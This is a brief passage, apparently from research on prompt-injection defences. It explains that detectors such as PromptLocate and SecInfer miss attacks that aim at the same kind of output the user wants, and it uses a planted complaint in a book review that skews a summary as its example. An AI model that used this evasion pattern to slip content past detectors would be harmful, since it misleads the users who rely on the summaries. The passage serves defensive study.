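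Like SecInfer, PromptLocate helps little when the attacker wants the same kind of answer as the user. For example, a hostile reviewer can turn a positive summary negative by adding a plausible complaint about a book's plot. The complaint contains no instruction for the detector to find, and a reader may not be able to tell it from an honest opinion.
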